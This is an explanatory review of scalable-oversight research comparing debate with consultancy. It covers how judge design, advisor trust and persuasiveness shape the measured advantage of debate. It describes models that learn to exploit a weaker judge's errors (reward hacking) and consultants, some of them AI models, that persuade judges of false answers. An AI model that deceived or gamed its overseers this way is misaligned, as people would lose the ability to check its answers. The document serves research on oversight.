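# How judge design affects the measured advantage of debate over consultancy

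## What are debate and consultancy, and how are they compared?

Debate and consultancy are two ways of advising a judge who knows less than the advisors do. In debate, two advisors argue for opposing answers to a question and can reply to each other. In consultancy, one advisor argues for one answer, which may be wrong. In both formats the judge, who may be a person or an AI model, reads the arguments and picks an answer. AI safety researchers run both formats on the same questions and compare how often the judge is right. They want to know whether a weaker judge can supervise a stronger AI system, a problem they call scalable oversight.

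The problem comes from how developers train language models, the systems behind chatbots. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's outputs, and training pushes the model towards highly rated ones. This works as long as the raters can tell good answers from bad ones. When they can't, training rewards a model for sounding truthful whether or not it is, as Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) point out in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. Replacing the human raters with a model doesn't solve this. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) think it natural that developers will use one generation of models to judge the next during training. The judge would then be the weaker party again, and the newer model could learn to exploit the judge's systematic errors, which is called reward hacking.

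### The 2018 proposal

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed giving the judge a second expert. Two agents see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, and a human decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum. The scheme depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which they treated as an empirical question. If the claim holds, an equally able opponent should expose a liar, and a model trained against copies of itself should become more honest.

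"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of choosing a holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited service takes only two weeks. Two strong opponents pick out the one line of argument that decides the question, so the judge only has to follow that line to its end and doesn't need a full list of the merits of Alaska and Bali.

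Irving and colleagues supported the idea with an analogy from complexity theory, the study of how hard problems are to solve. They replaced the human judge with an algorithm H that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows only as a power of the length of the question q. Working alone, H can solve the problems in the class P. If one agent gives H a supporting argument x to check, and the answer is yes whenever some x makes H(q, x) true, then H can decide the problems in NP, the class whose solutions are easy to check. If an opponent can reply with y, the first agent needs an x that survives every possible reply, or ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y). When the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate with perfect play can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and no time limit. Most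 theorists believe that PSPACE is far larger than NP. The single-agent setup is roughly what later researchers called consultancy, so in theory adding an opponent greatly extends what the same judge can decide.

In theory, the judge checks the last step without error, but people are subject to belief bias, meaning they tend to rate an argument by whether its conclusion fits what they already think. Irving and colleagues inferred from the theory that debate needs a judge above some threshold of ability, but they left open whether humans meet it. Nearly all the remedies they suggested concerned the judges: taking majority votes, giving better judges more weight, changing the instructions, and having judges practice.

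They also faced a practical obstacle that has shaped nearly every later experiment. Nobody in 2018 had an AI system that could out-argue people, so they gave the agents more information than the judge as a substitute for better reasoning. In their test, two agents saw an image of a handwritten digit, and the judge, a small neural network, saw only the few pixels that the agents chose to reveal. The judge named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time from six random pixels. When an honest agent and a liar chose the six pixels between them, the honest agent won 88.9% of the games. Part of that rise comes from the rules, because the liar had to commit to one wrong digit in advance and the judge then compared only two digits. When any wrong guess counted as a win for the liar, the honest agent won 74.4%. The experiment did not test a lone advisor, so it can't show how one would have done.

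### One question in two formats

Most later work uses text. Suppose the source is a science-fiction story several thousand words long, in which Captain Oduya turns her ship around a day before it reaches a colony. The question is why she turns back. Answer A is that the ship lacks the fuel to land and leave again. Answer B is that she realised the colony's distress call is fake. B is correct because, halfway through the story, she notices that the call contains the codeword of an officer who died years before. She tells her crew that the problem is fuel, to keep them calm.

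The advisors can read the whole story, but the judge sees only the question, the two answers and whatever the advisors write or quote. This difference is the information gap. Fictional stories work well for creating it because the judge's general knowledge is of little use. In the debates that Michael and colleagues ran, judges initially gave each answer a probability between 45% and 55% in 91% of cases.

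*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used three rounds. Under its rules, the debate might go like this. In the first round, both advisors write up to 150 words without seeing each other's text. The advisor for A quotes the captain's remark to the crew about fuel, and the advisor for B quotes the passage about the codeword. Software marks each quotation that matches the story, which is called quote verification. In the second round, each advisor has read the other's opening. B's advisor quotes the engineer's log, which shows the tanks two-thirds full, and argues that the captain lied to the crew. A's advisor replies that the codeword could be a coincidence. After a third round of the same kind, the judge reads the transcript and chooses an answer.

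In consultancy, the judge hears from only one advisor, the consultant. Suppose the consultant has to defend A. It writes up to 300 words about the fuel remark, which is a genuine quotation. When the judge asks whether anything else happened before the ship turned back, the consultant offers a second line about fuel and leaves out the codeword. After three rounds, the judge chooses an answer. The judge has read about as much text as in the debate but has seen no sign that the decisive passage exists. Khan and colleagues also ran every question with the consultant defending the other answer, and in that run the codeword would appear in the opening message.

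The rules vary between laboratories. The judges in the 2023 experiments stated their probabilities at every turn and decided when to stop. Khan and colleagues let the judge question the consultant but kept the judge silent in their standard debates, so the two formats differed in more than whether there was an opponent. They also tested a debate in which the judge could speak. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, did not let the judge ask questions in either format.

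### Why consultancy became the usual comparison

Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy as a worst case of RLHF, in which one person also faces one model with no opponent to object. An RLHF model may come to produce convincing falsehoods without anyone intending it, whereas in consultancy the experimenter tells the model to argue for a false answer half of the time. Arnesen and colleagues applied this parallel directly by training consultants to persuade a judge with no opponent present. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) extends the idea beyond training, describing a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer as being in a consultancy, which includes much ordinary chatbot use.

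In assigned consultancy, the experimenter chooses which answer the advisor argues for, while in open consultancy the advisor chooses. *Open consultancy* (Roger, 2024) proposed the open version as a stronger baseline, with the advisor trained on a reward for how convincing the judge finds its chosen side. If true answers are easier to argue for, even a scheming model earns the most reward by defending them. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) used the term more loosely. It trained no models, and its open consultancies were the assigned ones in which the assigned answer matched the one the model gave when asked directly.

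Researchers have repeatedly criticized the assigned version. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) argue in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* that beating it shows only that hearing both sides is better than hearing just the wrong side half of the time. Kenton and colleagues, who used it in 2024, thought it was likely a weak baseline for the same reason. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) switched to open consultancy so that their baseline would not be weakened by forcing consultants to argue for wrong answers.

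One of the researchers behind the consultancy experiments gave a reasonable defence of assigned consultancy in a reply to Roger's post. If an advisor is right 90% of the time, a judge who accepts everything scores 90% without supervising anything. If the advisor is instead assigned the correct answer half the time, a judge who always agrees does no better than chance, and debate and consultancy have the same starting point. On this view, open consultancy should be compared with open debate, where the advisors' own choice of answer also feeds into the format. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues, who are critical of assigned consultancy, illustrate the problem with open consultancy through an imaginary protocol called OpenTrust, in which the advisor picks an answer and the judge always believes it. With today's mostly truthful models, OpenTrust would beat any protocol that pairs a weak judge with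 a strong advisor.

Assigned consultancy tests what a judge can discern from a one-sided case. Open consultancy is closer to how people use AI advice, but its score depends on both the judge's discernment and the advisor's accuracy. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) add in *Confirmation bias* that assigned consultancy can't directly test whether a judge will be swayed merely by knowing the answer of a model that is usually right.

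### Measuring the difference

A debate or consultancy score is hard to interpret without knowing how well the judge does unaided and with full information. Experiments with an information gap therefore often test the judge under those two conditions as well.

| What the judge has | What its accuracy measures |
| --- | --- |
| The question and the two answers | What the judge already knows or can guess |
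| One consultant's case | What the judge can discern from one side |
| A debate | What the judge can discern from two sides that answer each other |
| The question, the answers and the full text | Roughly the best that advice about the text could achieve |

Khan and colleagues call the judge without advice the naive judge and the judge with the full text the expert judge. The naive score also shows whether a model saw the questions in training. It is also needed to tell whether debate helps, since debate can beat consultancy even when neither beats having no advice. In 2024 Kenton and colleagues said that strong evidence for debate would be a clear improvement over the unaided judge, or even a score equal to that of the judge with the text. Tasks without a hidden text, such as mathematics, have no equivalent of the expert judge in the table's last row. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through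 Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) measured the no-advice score in the first row differently, by asking each judge for an answer before the advice and again after it.

The debate advantage is the judge's accuracy with debate minus its accuracy with consultancy, in percentage points. For assigned consultancy the second figure is itself an average:

accuracy with consultancy = ½ × (accuracy when the consultant is right + accuracy when the consultant is wrong)

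If a hypothetical judge is correct 90% of the time with an honest consultant and 50% of the time with a dishonest one, its consultancy score is the average, 70%. If the same judge scores 82% with debate, the debate advantage is 12 points. A judge who believes every consultant scores 100% with honest ones and 0% with dishonest ones, which averages to 50%. A judge who tosses a coin also averages 50%. A reader can't distinguish these two judges from the average alone, which matters when a large debate advantage comes from a poor consultancy score.

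Some studies compare the formats by measures other than judge accuracy. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues are interested in the incentive a format gives the advisor, so they compare the probability the judge assigns to an advisor's answer when the advisor argues for the truth and when the same advisor argues for the falsehood. Their measure, the agent score difference, is the logarithm of the first probability minus the logarithm of the second, so probabilities of 0.8 and 0.6 give about 0.29. In a simultaneous debate between identical advisors, this is equivalent to a measure of judge accuracy, but in consultancy it is not. Elasky and colleagues avoided plain accuracy because their advisors chose their own answers and were often right, so a judge who approved every answer would have scored well. They used macro-F1, which scores the judge's "correct" and "incorrect" verdicts separately and weights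 the two equally.

### The judge as part of the experiment

All of these measures depend on a judge whom somebody had to choose and equip. The judge configuration is everything the experimenter fixes about that judge, and it has several parts:

- Who or what the judge is, including any training. Arnesen and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4 Turbo, a model of that period, partly because the untrained version agreed with consultants too readily.
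- The instructions. Khan and colleagues told judges to trust only verified quotations. The 2023 judges had no order to punish every exposed lie.
- The aids. Besides quote verification, Michael and colleagues gave judges a side panel that arranged the quotations in the order of the story.
- What the judge sees and can do: which advisor comes first, how many rounds there are, whether questions are possible, whether the judge commits to an answer beforehand.
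- The rewards. In the 2023 experiments a judge's score was log₂(p) − 0.05t, where p is the final probability on the correct answer and t is the number of times the judge prolonged the session. The formula favours honest probabilities and discourages dawdling.

Any of these can raise or lower accuracy without changing the debate advantage. Suppose a new aid lifts the made-up judge's accuracy from 82% to 88% with debate and from 70% to 76% with consultancy. The judge has improved, but the advantage is still 12 points. If the same aid had lifted accuracy with consultancy to 84%, the advantage would have shrunk to 4 points. That change of minus 8 points is an interaction effect, which is the amount by which a change in judge design alters the gap between the formats.

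A reported advantage for debate has two possible explanations. It may come from the format itself, because an opponent who can reply exposes falsehoods for any reasonably competent judge. In that case, the gap should stay roughly the same with a different judge. Or it may depend on combining the format with a certain judge, perhaps one who trusts lone advisors too much or has a quotation checker, in which case a different judge could shrink or reverse the gap. This matters to developers who train a model with debate, because they will have to supply their own judge, which is unlikely to match the one in the published experiment.

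## What advantage have experiments reported, and with what judges?

The first experiments with human judges found no benefit from debate, but most comparisons with assigned consultancy since 2023 have found one. Debate's advantage was about 10 percentage points in three experiments with human judges and 22 points in one experiment with a language model judge. These advantages are hard to compare because the judges differ in many ways at once.

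### Two null results in 2022

The early experiments used QuALITY, a collection of multiple-choice questions about long texts, most of them science-fiction stories of about 5,000 words. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, hired 14 experienced writers to read the stories. For each question, the writers produced one argument for the correct answer and one for a wrong answer, each with up to 500 characters and one to three short supporting extracts.

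The judges were 194 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They could open the story for only 90 seconds. Each worker did three versions of the task: the story alone, the story with the extracts for both answers, and the story with the extracts and the arguments. Workers were most accurate with the extracts and no arguments, and least accurate with the story alone. In a follow-up survey of 91 workers, a quarter said they mistrusted the arguments.

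One possible reason is that the writers didn't see the other side's case, so they couldn't point out its flaws. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, therefore added a round of counter-arguments. They also chose their judges more carefully, keeping the 16 best performers from a pilot group of 32. Judges had up to five minutes for each judgment and could abstain if unsure.

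Judges were right 72.2% of the time and wrong 20.7% of the time when they saw arguments and counter-arguments, compared with 74.8% and 17.5% when they saw only the story and the extracts. The difference was not statistically significant. When the researchers changed the payment rules so that abstaining paid off unless a judge was at least 75% sure, judges were wrong 13.3% of the time with arguments and 13.7% without.

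Neither experiment included a consultant. The baseline in both was a judge who had brief access to the story and saw evidence picked out for both answers, which is probably much harder to beat than a judge with a lone advisor who is wrong half the time. The null results suggest that arguments add little for a judge who already has evidence from both sides, but they aren't a test of whether two advisors are better than one.

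### People arguing before people

Michael and colleagues ran the first comparison with consultancy in 2023, again on QuALITY stories. They used the hardest questions, which most readers got wrong after 45 seconds with the story and all readers got right with unlimited time. This time the judge could not open the story at all.

The 19 participants, who served as both advisors and judges, were 12 undergraduates from the New York University debate team, six members of the research team and one master's student. Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies, a debate advantage of 10 percentage points. The researchers estimated that ambiguous or faulty questions would limit even a well-informed judge to about 92.5% accuracy.

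The p-value for the gap was 0.04, so a difference at least this large would appear about 4% of the time if the two formats were equally good. If the sessions are treated as independent, a standard 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0 to 21 points. The result supports some advantage for debate but leaves its size uncertain. The sessions weren't fully independent, since judges and stories recurred. When the researchers allowed for differences between individual judges, the p-value was 0.0487, just under the usual threshold of 0.05.

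Debate had the advantage even though it gave judges less to read. Debates were about two-thirds as long as consultancies, and judges ended them after 2.7 rounds on average, compared with 4.0 for consultancies. Consultants also quoted slightly more of the story per round than the two debaters did together.

It is harder to rule out that timing affected the gap. The team collected debates from February to August 2023 but only developed the consultancy format in June. By then the participants had plenty of practice at judging debates but were still learning to question a consultant. In feedback sessions they worked out tactics such as asking for quotations from the beginning and end of the story, or presenting the consultant with their own version of the opposing case. The gap might have been smaller if judges had practised both formats equally. However, the consultancy judges had more general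 experience by the summer, which could have narrowed the gap.

The team also replaced the human advisors with GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, and kept human judges. Debate's advantage disappeared, with judges right in 78% of 87 debates and 80% of 76 consultancies. GPT-4 was a weak advocate in 2023 and often repeated quotations. Repeats made up 35% of the quoted material in its debates, compared with 3% in the human ones. The samples are small, so the result is compatible with a true difference of 10 points in either direction.

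### Model advisors and larger samples

Khan and colleagues also used QuALITY, but with stronger advisors. For each turn, GPT-4 Turbo wrote 16 drafts, and another copy of the model, playing a judge who hadn't read the story, picked the most persuasive one. In the main human experiment, 21 judges made 953 judgments on 47 questions.

These judges had more formal preparation than any earlier group. The researchers recruited 30 paid workers and trained them for a week, showing them the correct answer after each judgment. They then tested the workers for a week without showing the answers, and dropped those who often disagreed with the others or explained their decisions poorly. The remaining judges played a game that teaches people to state probabilities accurately.

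Human judges were right 88% of the time with debate and 78% with consultancy. Each format had a static version, in which the judge read a finished transcript, and an interactive version, in which the judge could ask questions. The static consultancy transcripts included questions that GPT-4 Turbo had asked the consultant. Judges were more accurate with debate in both the static version (p = 0.001) and the interactive version (p = 0.048). Several people judged each question in each format, so the 953 judgments contain less information than 953 judgments of different questions would.

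In a separate test on 24 other questions, people without any advice were right 60% of the time. Earlier readers with the full text had scored 89% on QuALITY's hard questions, and the researchers expected that readers could score at least as high on their own, more strictly filtered set. Debate therefore brought human judges close to the accuracy they could have reached by reading the story.

When GPT-4 Turbo judged the same questions as the human judges, it was right 76% of the time with debate and 54% with consultancy. It scored 48% without advice and 92.5% with the full text of the story. Debate's advantage was 10 points with human judges and 22 points with the model. The gap was wider because the model's accuracy was 24 points lower than the humans' with consultancy but only 12 points lower with debate. On a larger set of 400 questions, debate also beat consultancy for every model tested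 as a judge without access to the text.

Kenton and colleagues asked whether the advantage extends beyond hidden stories. They used nine tasks with 128 questions each:

- Three tasks had a hidden text. These were QuALITY, a set of yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia articles, and a set of graduate-level science questions for which the advisors could read an expert's explanation.
- Five tasks had no hidden text. They covered general knowledge, mathematics, formal logic, common misconceptions and the same science questions without the explanation.
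- One task combined college-level questions with images that everyone could see.

Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model, wrote the arguments. The judges were Gemini 1.5 Pro itself and three weaker models: Gemini 1.0 Pro, GPT-3.5 and Gemma 7B. Only Gemini 1.5 Pro could judge the image task.

Debate beat assigned consultancy across the tasks. The researchers tested the differences by repeatedly shuffling results between the formats and counting how often chance produced a gap as large as the real one. Debate's lead was statistically significant for tasks with and without a hidden text. The evidence is weaker for images, where the paper's main text describes consultancy as significantly worse, but an appendix excludes the image task from the significant differences between debate and consultancy. The paper shows accuracies in charts and gives no headline figures to compare with 76% and 54%. Elasky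 and colleagues describe debate's gains over consultancy in this paper as smaller than those in the experiments with hidden stories.

Debate's advantage over no advice was less consistent. Debate generally helped on the hidden-text tasks, but on the others it gave the weaker judges little or no improvement. In preliminary work, Khan and colleagues had also found that GPT-4 debaters did not make Claude 2, a weaker model, more accurate on general-knowledge questions than it was alone. On such tasks, debate may beat consultancy largely because a one-sided case misleads the judge more than a debate does.

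The advisors in all these experiments were people or prompted models, but Arnesen and colleagues trained models to win debates against copies of themselves and found that judge accuracy improved. They also fine-tuned the judge, an approach Kenton and colleagues had suggested because they suspected that ordinary training prepares models to answer questions directly and leaves them less able to assess a debate. Recchia and colleagues point out that the strongest baseline in the self-play study was double consultancy, where the judge sees a separate case for each answer.

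### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro are now several generations old. Newer comparisons exist, but few repeat the earlier designs.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested claims about COVID-19 instead of questions about fiction. Its judges, recruited through the research platform Prolific, already held mainstream or sceptical views about the disease, whereas judges of questions about fiction had almost no prior opinions. After quality checks, the study had 448 sessions in each format. Judges were right in 70.1% of debates and 60.0% of consultancies, a significant difference (p < 0.01).

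There were far fewer judges than sessions. Participants completed an average of 8.8 debates or 6.6 consultancies, which implies about 51 people judging debates and 68 judging consultancies. If we treat the sessions as independent, the 95% interval for the gap is about 4 to 16 points, but accounting for repeated judging by the same people could widen it.

In before-and-after tests that Carro and colleagues ran in 2026, people corrected their judgments through debate. With a single consultant, their accuracy did not change detectably (51.25% before the advice, 48.75% after). Debate had mixed effects on the model judges. In one setting it raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.85% to 90.40% (p = 0.044), while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.26% to 78.95% (p = 0.068).

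These figures for the two models compare debate with the judge's own earlier answer, not with consultancy. The judges' initial accuracy is also very different from that in the QuALITY experiments. A judge who is already right 85% of the time has much less to gain from advice than one guessing about an unseen story, and more to lose from a persuasive falsehood.

Elasky and colleagues tested debate in domains with checkable answers, comparing it with consultancy and with a judge who saw only the proposed answer. They concluded that debate helps weak judges reward stronger models. They used open consultancy and reported macro-F1, so their results aren't directly comparable with accuracy gaps between debate and assigned consultancy.

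### How far have the results been repeated?

Judges have fairly consistently done better with debate than with assigned consultancy. This was true with human advisors in 2023, with model advisors and both human and model judges in 2024, and with human judges of real-world claims in 2025. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, published in September 2026, still cites the studies by Michael, Khan and Kenton and their colleagues as the evidence that judges do worse with consultancy. That summary omits the 2023 finding that human judges who heard GPT-4 did no better with debate.

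Khan and colleagues came close to repeating that exceptional case in the first of several trials they ran with human judges before their main experiment. The trial, in November 2023, used the same long-context version of GPT-4 as Michael and colleagues, without selecting the best of several drafts. It produced 567 judgments on 32 questions, and debate beat consultancy. The advisors' model and the type of question were much the same in both experiments, but the judges, prompts and rules had changed. Those changes may explain why an advantage appeared, but so may chance, because the 2023 estimate was so imprecise.

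The later trials varied the model, the prompts and the length of the arguments. Debate outperformed consultancy in every trial that included both formats, and accuracy with static debate stayed between 86% and 92%. One trial gave the consultant twice as many words per turn as each debater, to check whether longer transcripts explained debate's lead. Debate still did better, so transcript length did not explain the lead. These trials make the result more credible for that pool of judges, but they are weaker evidence about other judges because the same selected group took part throughout.

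Three experiments with human judges show a gap of about 10 points: 84% against 74%, 88% against 78%, and 70% against 60%. The gap may not be a stable property of human judgment, because the advisors, the questions and the judges' prior knowledge all changed between these experiments, and the effects of those changes could have cancelled out. Each gap is also uncertain enough that the true gaps could differ substantially.

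Among experiments with model judges, Kenton and colleagues came closest to repeating the work of Khan and colleagues. They adapted its prompts and included QuALITY as one of their nine tasks. Using other models, they also found an advantage for debate over consultancy. Newer judges such as GPT-5.2 have so far been used mostly in experiments on a different question.

### Which judge features change together?

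The table compares the judges in the three studies that *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* cites.

| Study and judge | Quote verification | What the judge knew about the advisor's honesty | Order balancing | Judge questions allowed | Debate accuracy | Consultancy accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Michael and colleagues: people judging human advisors | Yes | Judges also served as advisors and knew the rules | Answers assigned to debaters at random | In both formats | 84% | 74% |
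| Michael and colleagues: people judging GPT-4 | Yes | As above | As above | In both formats | 78% | 80% |
| Khan and colleagues: 21 trained workers | Yes | Correct answers shown during training | Answer order random | Static: GPT-4 Turbo questioned the consultant. Interactive: judge asked in both formats | 88% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues: GPT-4 Turbo | Yes | Prompt said the consultant might argue for either the correct or the incorrect answer | Each debate judged in both orders | In consultancy only | 76% | 54% |
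| Kenton and colleagues: four models | Only on tasks with a hidden text | Same information as GPT-4 Turbo above | Both orders in most runs | In consultancy only | Higher, shown in charts | Lower, shown in charts |

Every comparison that hides a text also uses quote verification. When Kenton and colleagues removed the hidden text, they also removed quote verification, because there was nothing left to quote. If the debate advantage is larger on hidden-text tasks, the reason could be the information gap, quote verification or both.

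The judges differed very little in what they knew about the advisor. All of them had some reason to think that a consultant might be defending a falsehood. The model judges' prompts mentioned this possibility but not the odds, which were one in two. None of these headline results comes from judges who assumed the advisor was sincere, as many ordinary chatbot users probably would, so comparing the studies can't show how much a warning helps.

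Experiments with human judges and experiments with model judges differed in more than the type of judge. The human judges practised, received feedback or training, and stated probabilities. The models worked from written instructions and, in the main results, chose an answer. Researchers usually showed models each debate in both orders but people only one. The rules on judges' questions also differed.

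In the experiment by Khan and colleagues, GPT-4 Turbo selected the most persuasive of 16 drafts from the advisors and later judged the selected arguments. Human judges read arguments selected in the same way, so those arguments were tuned to the model's preferences rather than to human ones. This may partly explain why accuracy with consultancy was 54% for the model and 78% for people. We therefore can't attribute the 12-point difference between their debate advantages to the judge's ability alone, because it reflects the whole change in set-up.

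Kenton and colleagues also gave consultants and debaters the same limit of 150 words per turn, so a debate could contain twice as much argument as a consultancy. In the earlier studies, consultants had a double allowance. The extra text probably mattered little, since Kenton and colleagues found no significant effect when they cut either format from three rounds to one. Still, the different limits are another reason not to compare their gap directly with the earlier ones.

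Even more changed between the null results of 2022 and the positive result of 2023. Michael and colleagues cite longer debates, questions from the judge and the complete removal of the story as likely reasons for their different result. They also used experienced debaters instead of crowdworkers and freelancers, and compared debate with consultancy instead of with extracts for both answers. Any of these changes could have produced the advantage.

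Experiments that change one feature at a time are more informative. Khan and colleagues found that human judges were equally accurate in static and interactive debates, which suggests that staying silent did not lower those judges' accuracy. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025) allows a similar test of one-sided advice, because it includes both a format called Propaganda, in which the judge hears one side and can't reply, and a consultancy in which the judge can ask follow-up questions. The judge is GPT-4o mini with basic instructions, and the task is 100 school mathematics problems. Because the judge and the problems are the same in both formats, a difference in results shows what the judge gains from asking questions.

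## How does trust in a lone advisor affect the consultancy score?

Trusting the advisor lowers a judge's accuracy when half of all advisors are wrong and can raise it when most are right. In assigned consultancy, the experimenter sets the proportion of advisors who are wrong, which partly determines whether debate scores higher than consultancy.

### Two accuracies in one score

Let p be the share of consultants who argue for the correct answer. Then:

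consultancy accuracy = p × A(honest) + (1 − p) × A(dishonest)

A(honest) is the judge's accuracy with consultants who defend the correct answer, and A(dishonest) is the accuracy with those who defend a wrong one. A consultant who defends a wrong answer counts as dishonest even if they sincerely believe it. A judge who always agrees with the consultant scores p, the share of consultations in which the consultant defends the correct answer.

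With an even split, the score also shows how well the judge tells right answers from wrong ones. Rejecting a wrong answer is the opposite of accepting it, so the formula can be rearranged:

accuracy at p = 0.5 = ½ + ½ × (share of right answers accepted − share of wrong answers accepted)

When Khan and colleagues used GPT-4 Turbo as a judge, it scored 54% with consultancy, which means it accepted right answers only 8 percentage points more often than wrong ones. The human judges scored 78%, a gap of 56 points. The model's small gap could mean either that it believed nearly every consultant or that it was close to guessing.

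### A model of advisor trust

Signal detection theory, a standard tool in psychology, separates how well people can tell two things apart from how readily they say yes. In a simple version for consultancy, the judge reduces the consultant's case to one number, which is positive if the case seems to support the consultant's answer. The number averages d for honest consultants and −d for dishonest ones, with random noise that has a standard deviation of 1. The judge adds a fixed amount b, the advisor trust, and accepts the answer if the total is above zero.

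The judge accepts an honest consultant's answer when d + b + noise is above zero. This happens with probability Φ(d + b), where Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below x. The judge rejects a dishonest consultant's answer when −d + b + noise is below zero, which has probability Φ(d − b). With an even split:

consultancy accuracy = ½[Φ(d + b) + Φ(d − b)]

In a debate, each answer has one advisor, so trust in advisors favours neither answer. If the debate gives the judge equally informative evidence, an unbiased judge scores Φ(d).

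When d = 1 and b = 1, the judge is right 98% of the time with honest consultants and 50% of the time with dishonest ones, an average of about 74%. The debate judge scores about 84%, which is 10 points higher even though the evidence is equally informative in both formats. These values are illustrative and not fitted to any study. The two scores happen to match those of the 2023 experiment with human advisors, but the match doesn't show that trust caused the gap there.

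In the table, d is fixed at 1 and the judge's trust varies. The last two columns show consultancy accuracy when 50% and 80% of consultants are right.

| Advisor trust (b) | Honest consultant | Dishonest consultant | Overall, p = 0.5 | Overall, p = 0.8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 84% | 84% | 84% | 84% |
| 0.5 | 93% | 69% | 81% | 88% |
| 0.69 | 95% | 62% | 79% | 89% |
| 1 | 98% | 50% | 74% | 88% |
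| 2 | 99.9% | 16% | 58% | 83% |
| Always agrees | 100% | 0% | 50% | 80% |

When half the consultants are honest and half are dishonest, any trust lowers the consultancy score, although a little trust lowers it by only a few points. The same amount of distrust lowers it equally. A judge with b = −1 is right 50% of the time with honest consultants and 98% of the time with dishonest ones, which again averages 74%.

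When 80% of consultants are right, the judge with b = 1 scores about 88% and beats the debate judge's 84%. Some trust is now rational, because a consultant's endorsement is itself evidence for an answer. The best amount is:

b = ln(p / (1 − p)) / 2d

This is about 0.69 when p = 0.8 and d = 1. At p = 0.5 the logarithm is zero, so the best judge gives the consultant no extra credit. For the judge with b = 1, consultancy scores higher than debate once more than about 72% of consultants are right.

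A judge who looks gullible in an experiment may therefore have a level of trust that suits ordinary life. In this model, b = 1 is the ideal amount of trust when advisors are right 88% of the time. A judge used to such advisors would do well with them but lose 10 points in an experiment where advisors are right half the time.

The model also puts debate at a slight disadvantage at high values of p. If the judge knew that one debater had freely chosen its answer and that such choices were usually right, the judge could lean towards that debater. The two formats would then tie, because the judge would have the same evidence and the same lean in both.

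### Accuracy with honest and dishonest consultants

Michael and colleagues reported that dishonest human consultants deceived their judges 40% of the time, so judges with dishonest consultants were right 60% of the time. Overall accuracy was 74%, so if the honest and dishonest groups were about equal in size, accuracy with honest consultants was about 88%.

In the model, a split of 88% and 60% corresponds to d of about 0.71 and b of about 0.46. If their trust had been zero, those judges would have scored about 76%. By this estimate, excess trust explains only about 2 points of debate's 10-point advantage, and the other 8 come from the weaker evidence in a one-sided case.

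The 60% estimate is imprecise because only about half of the 96 consultancies had a dishonest consultant. Its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 46% to 74%. If the true split were 98% and 50%, the average would still be 74%, but trust would explain the whole gap. The experiment was too small to distinguish between the two explanations.

The pattern reversed when GPT-4 was the consultant. Judges were right 87% of the time when it defended a wrong answer and only 74% when it defended the correct one, so they were slightly too suspicious. Michael and colleagues suggest that judges could easily spot a badly told lie, but an honest consultant could never fully remove their doubt. The judges had also learned to ask GPT-4 to summarize the whole story or discuss the other answer, and its replies often revealed when it was lying. Trust therefore can't have lowered the consultancy score in this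 case.

Khan and colleagues used stronger models as consultants and found the more familiar pattern, in which dishonest consultants lowered human judges' accuracy. The judges' individual scores also differed mostly when the consultant was dishonest. With honest consultants, they varied about as little as in debate. Recruiting different judges could therefore noticeably change the consultancy score while barely changing the debate score.

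The same researchers read every session in which a human judge had chosen wrongly and labelled the errors. An error could have several labels. In 14% of the consultancy errors, they found the judge too trusting, meaning that the judge went along with a dishonest consultant who had offered no plausible evidence. In 74%, they found that the judge failed to extract the key evidence from the consultant. Michael and colleagues put 52% of their consultancy errors in a similar category.

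Based on these figures, missing evidence seems to lower the consultancy score more than blind trust does, at least with trained human judges, but the two causes are hard to separate. Suppose a judge asks for evidence against the consultant's answer and receives none. The consultant may be honest and have none to give, or dishonest and hiding it. A judge who then accepts the answer lacks information but is also giving the consultant the benefit of the doubt. In the model, the lack of information lowers d and the benefit of the doubt raises b.

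### What happens as consultants become more persuasive

Khan and colleagues also varied the persuasiveness of the consultants by changing how many drafts of each argument they selected from. As the number of drafts grew, dishonest consultants gained more than honest ones, and GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy as a judge fell. In debate, more persuasive advisors made the judge more accurate.

The researchers think ordinary training had already made these models good at defending correct answers and poor at defending wrong ones, so choosing among many drafts helped most with the wrong ones. Consistent with this, human judges' accuracy differed less between honest and dishonest consultants when two weaker models served as consultants than when GPT-4 Turbo did.

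Judge accuracy rose when Arnesen and colleagues trained debaters, but not when they trained consultants to persuade. Accuracy with trained consultants had fallen in the earlier experiment but didn't in this one, perhaps because Arnesen and colleagues fine-tuned their judge not to agree too easily.

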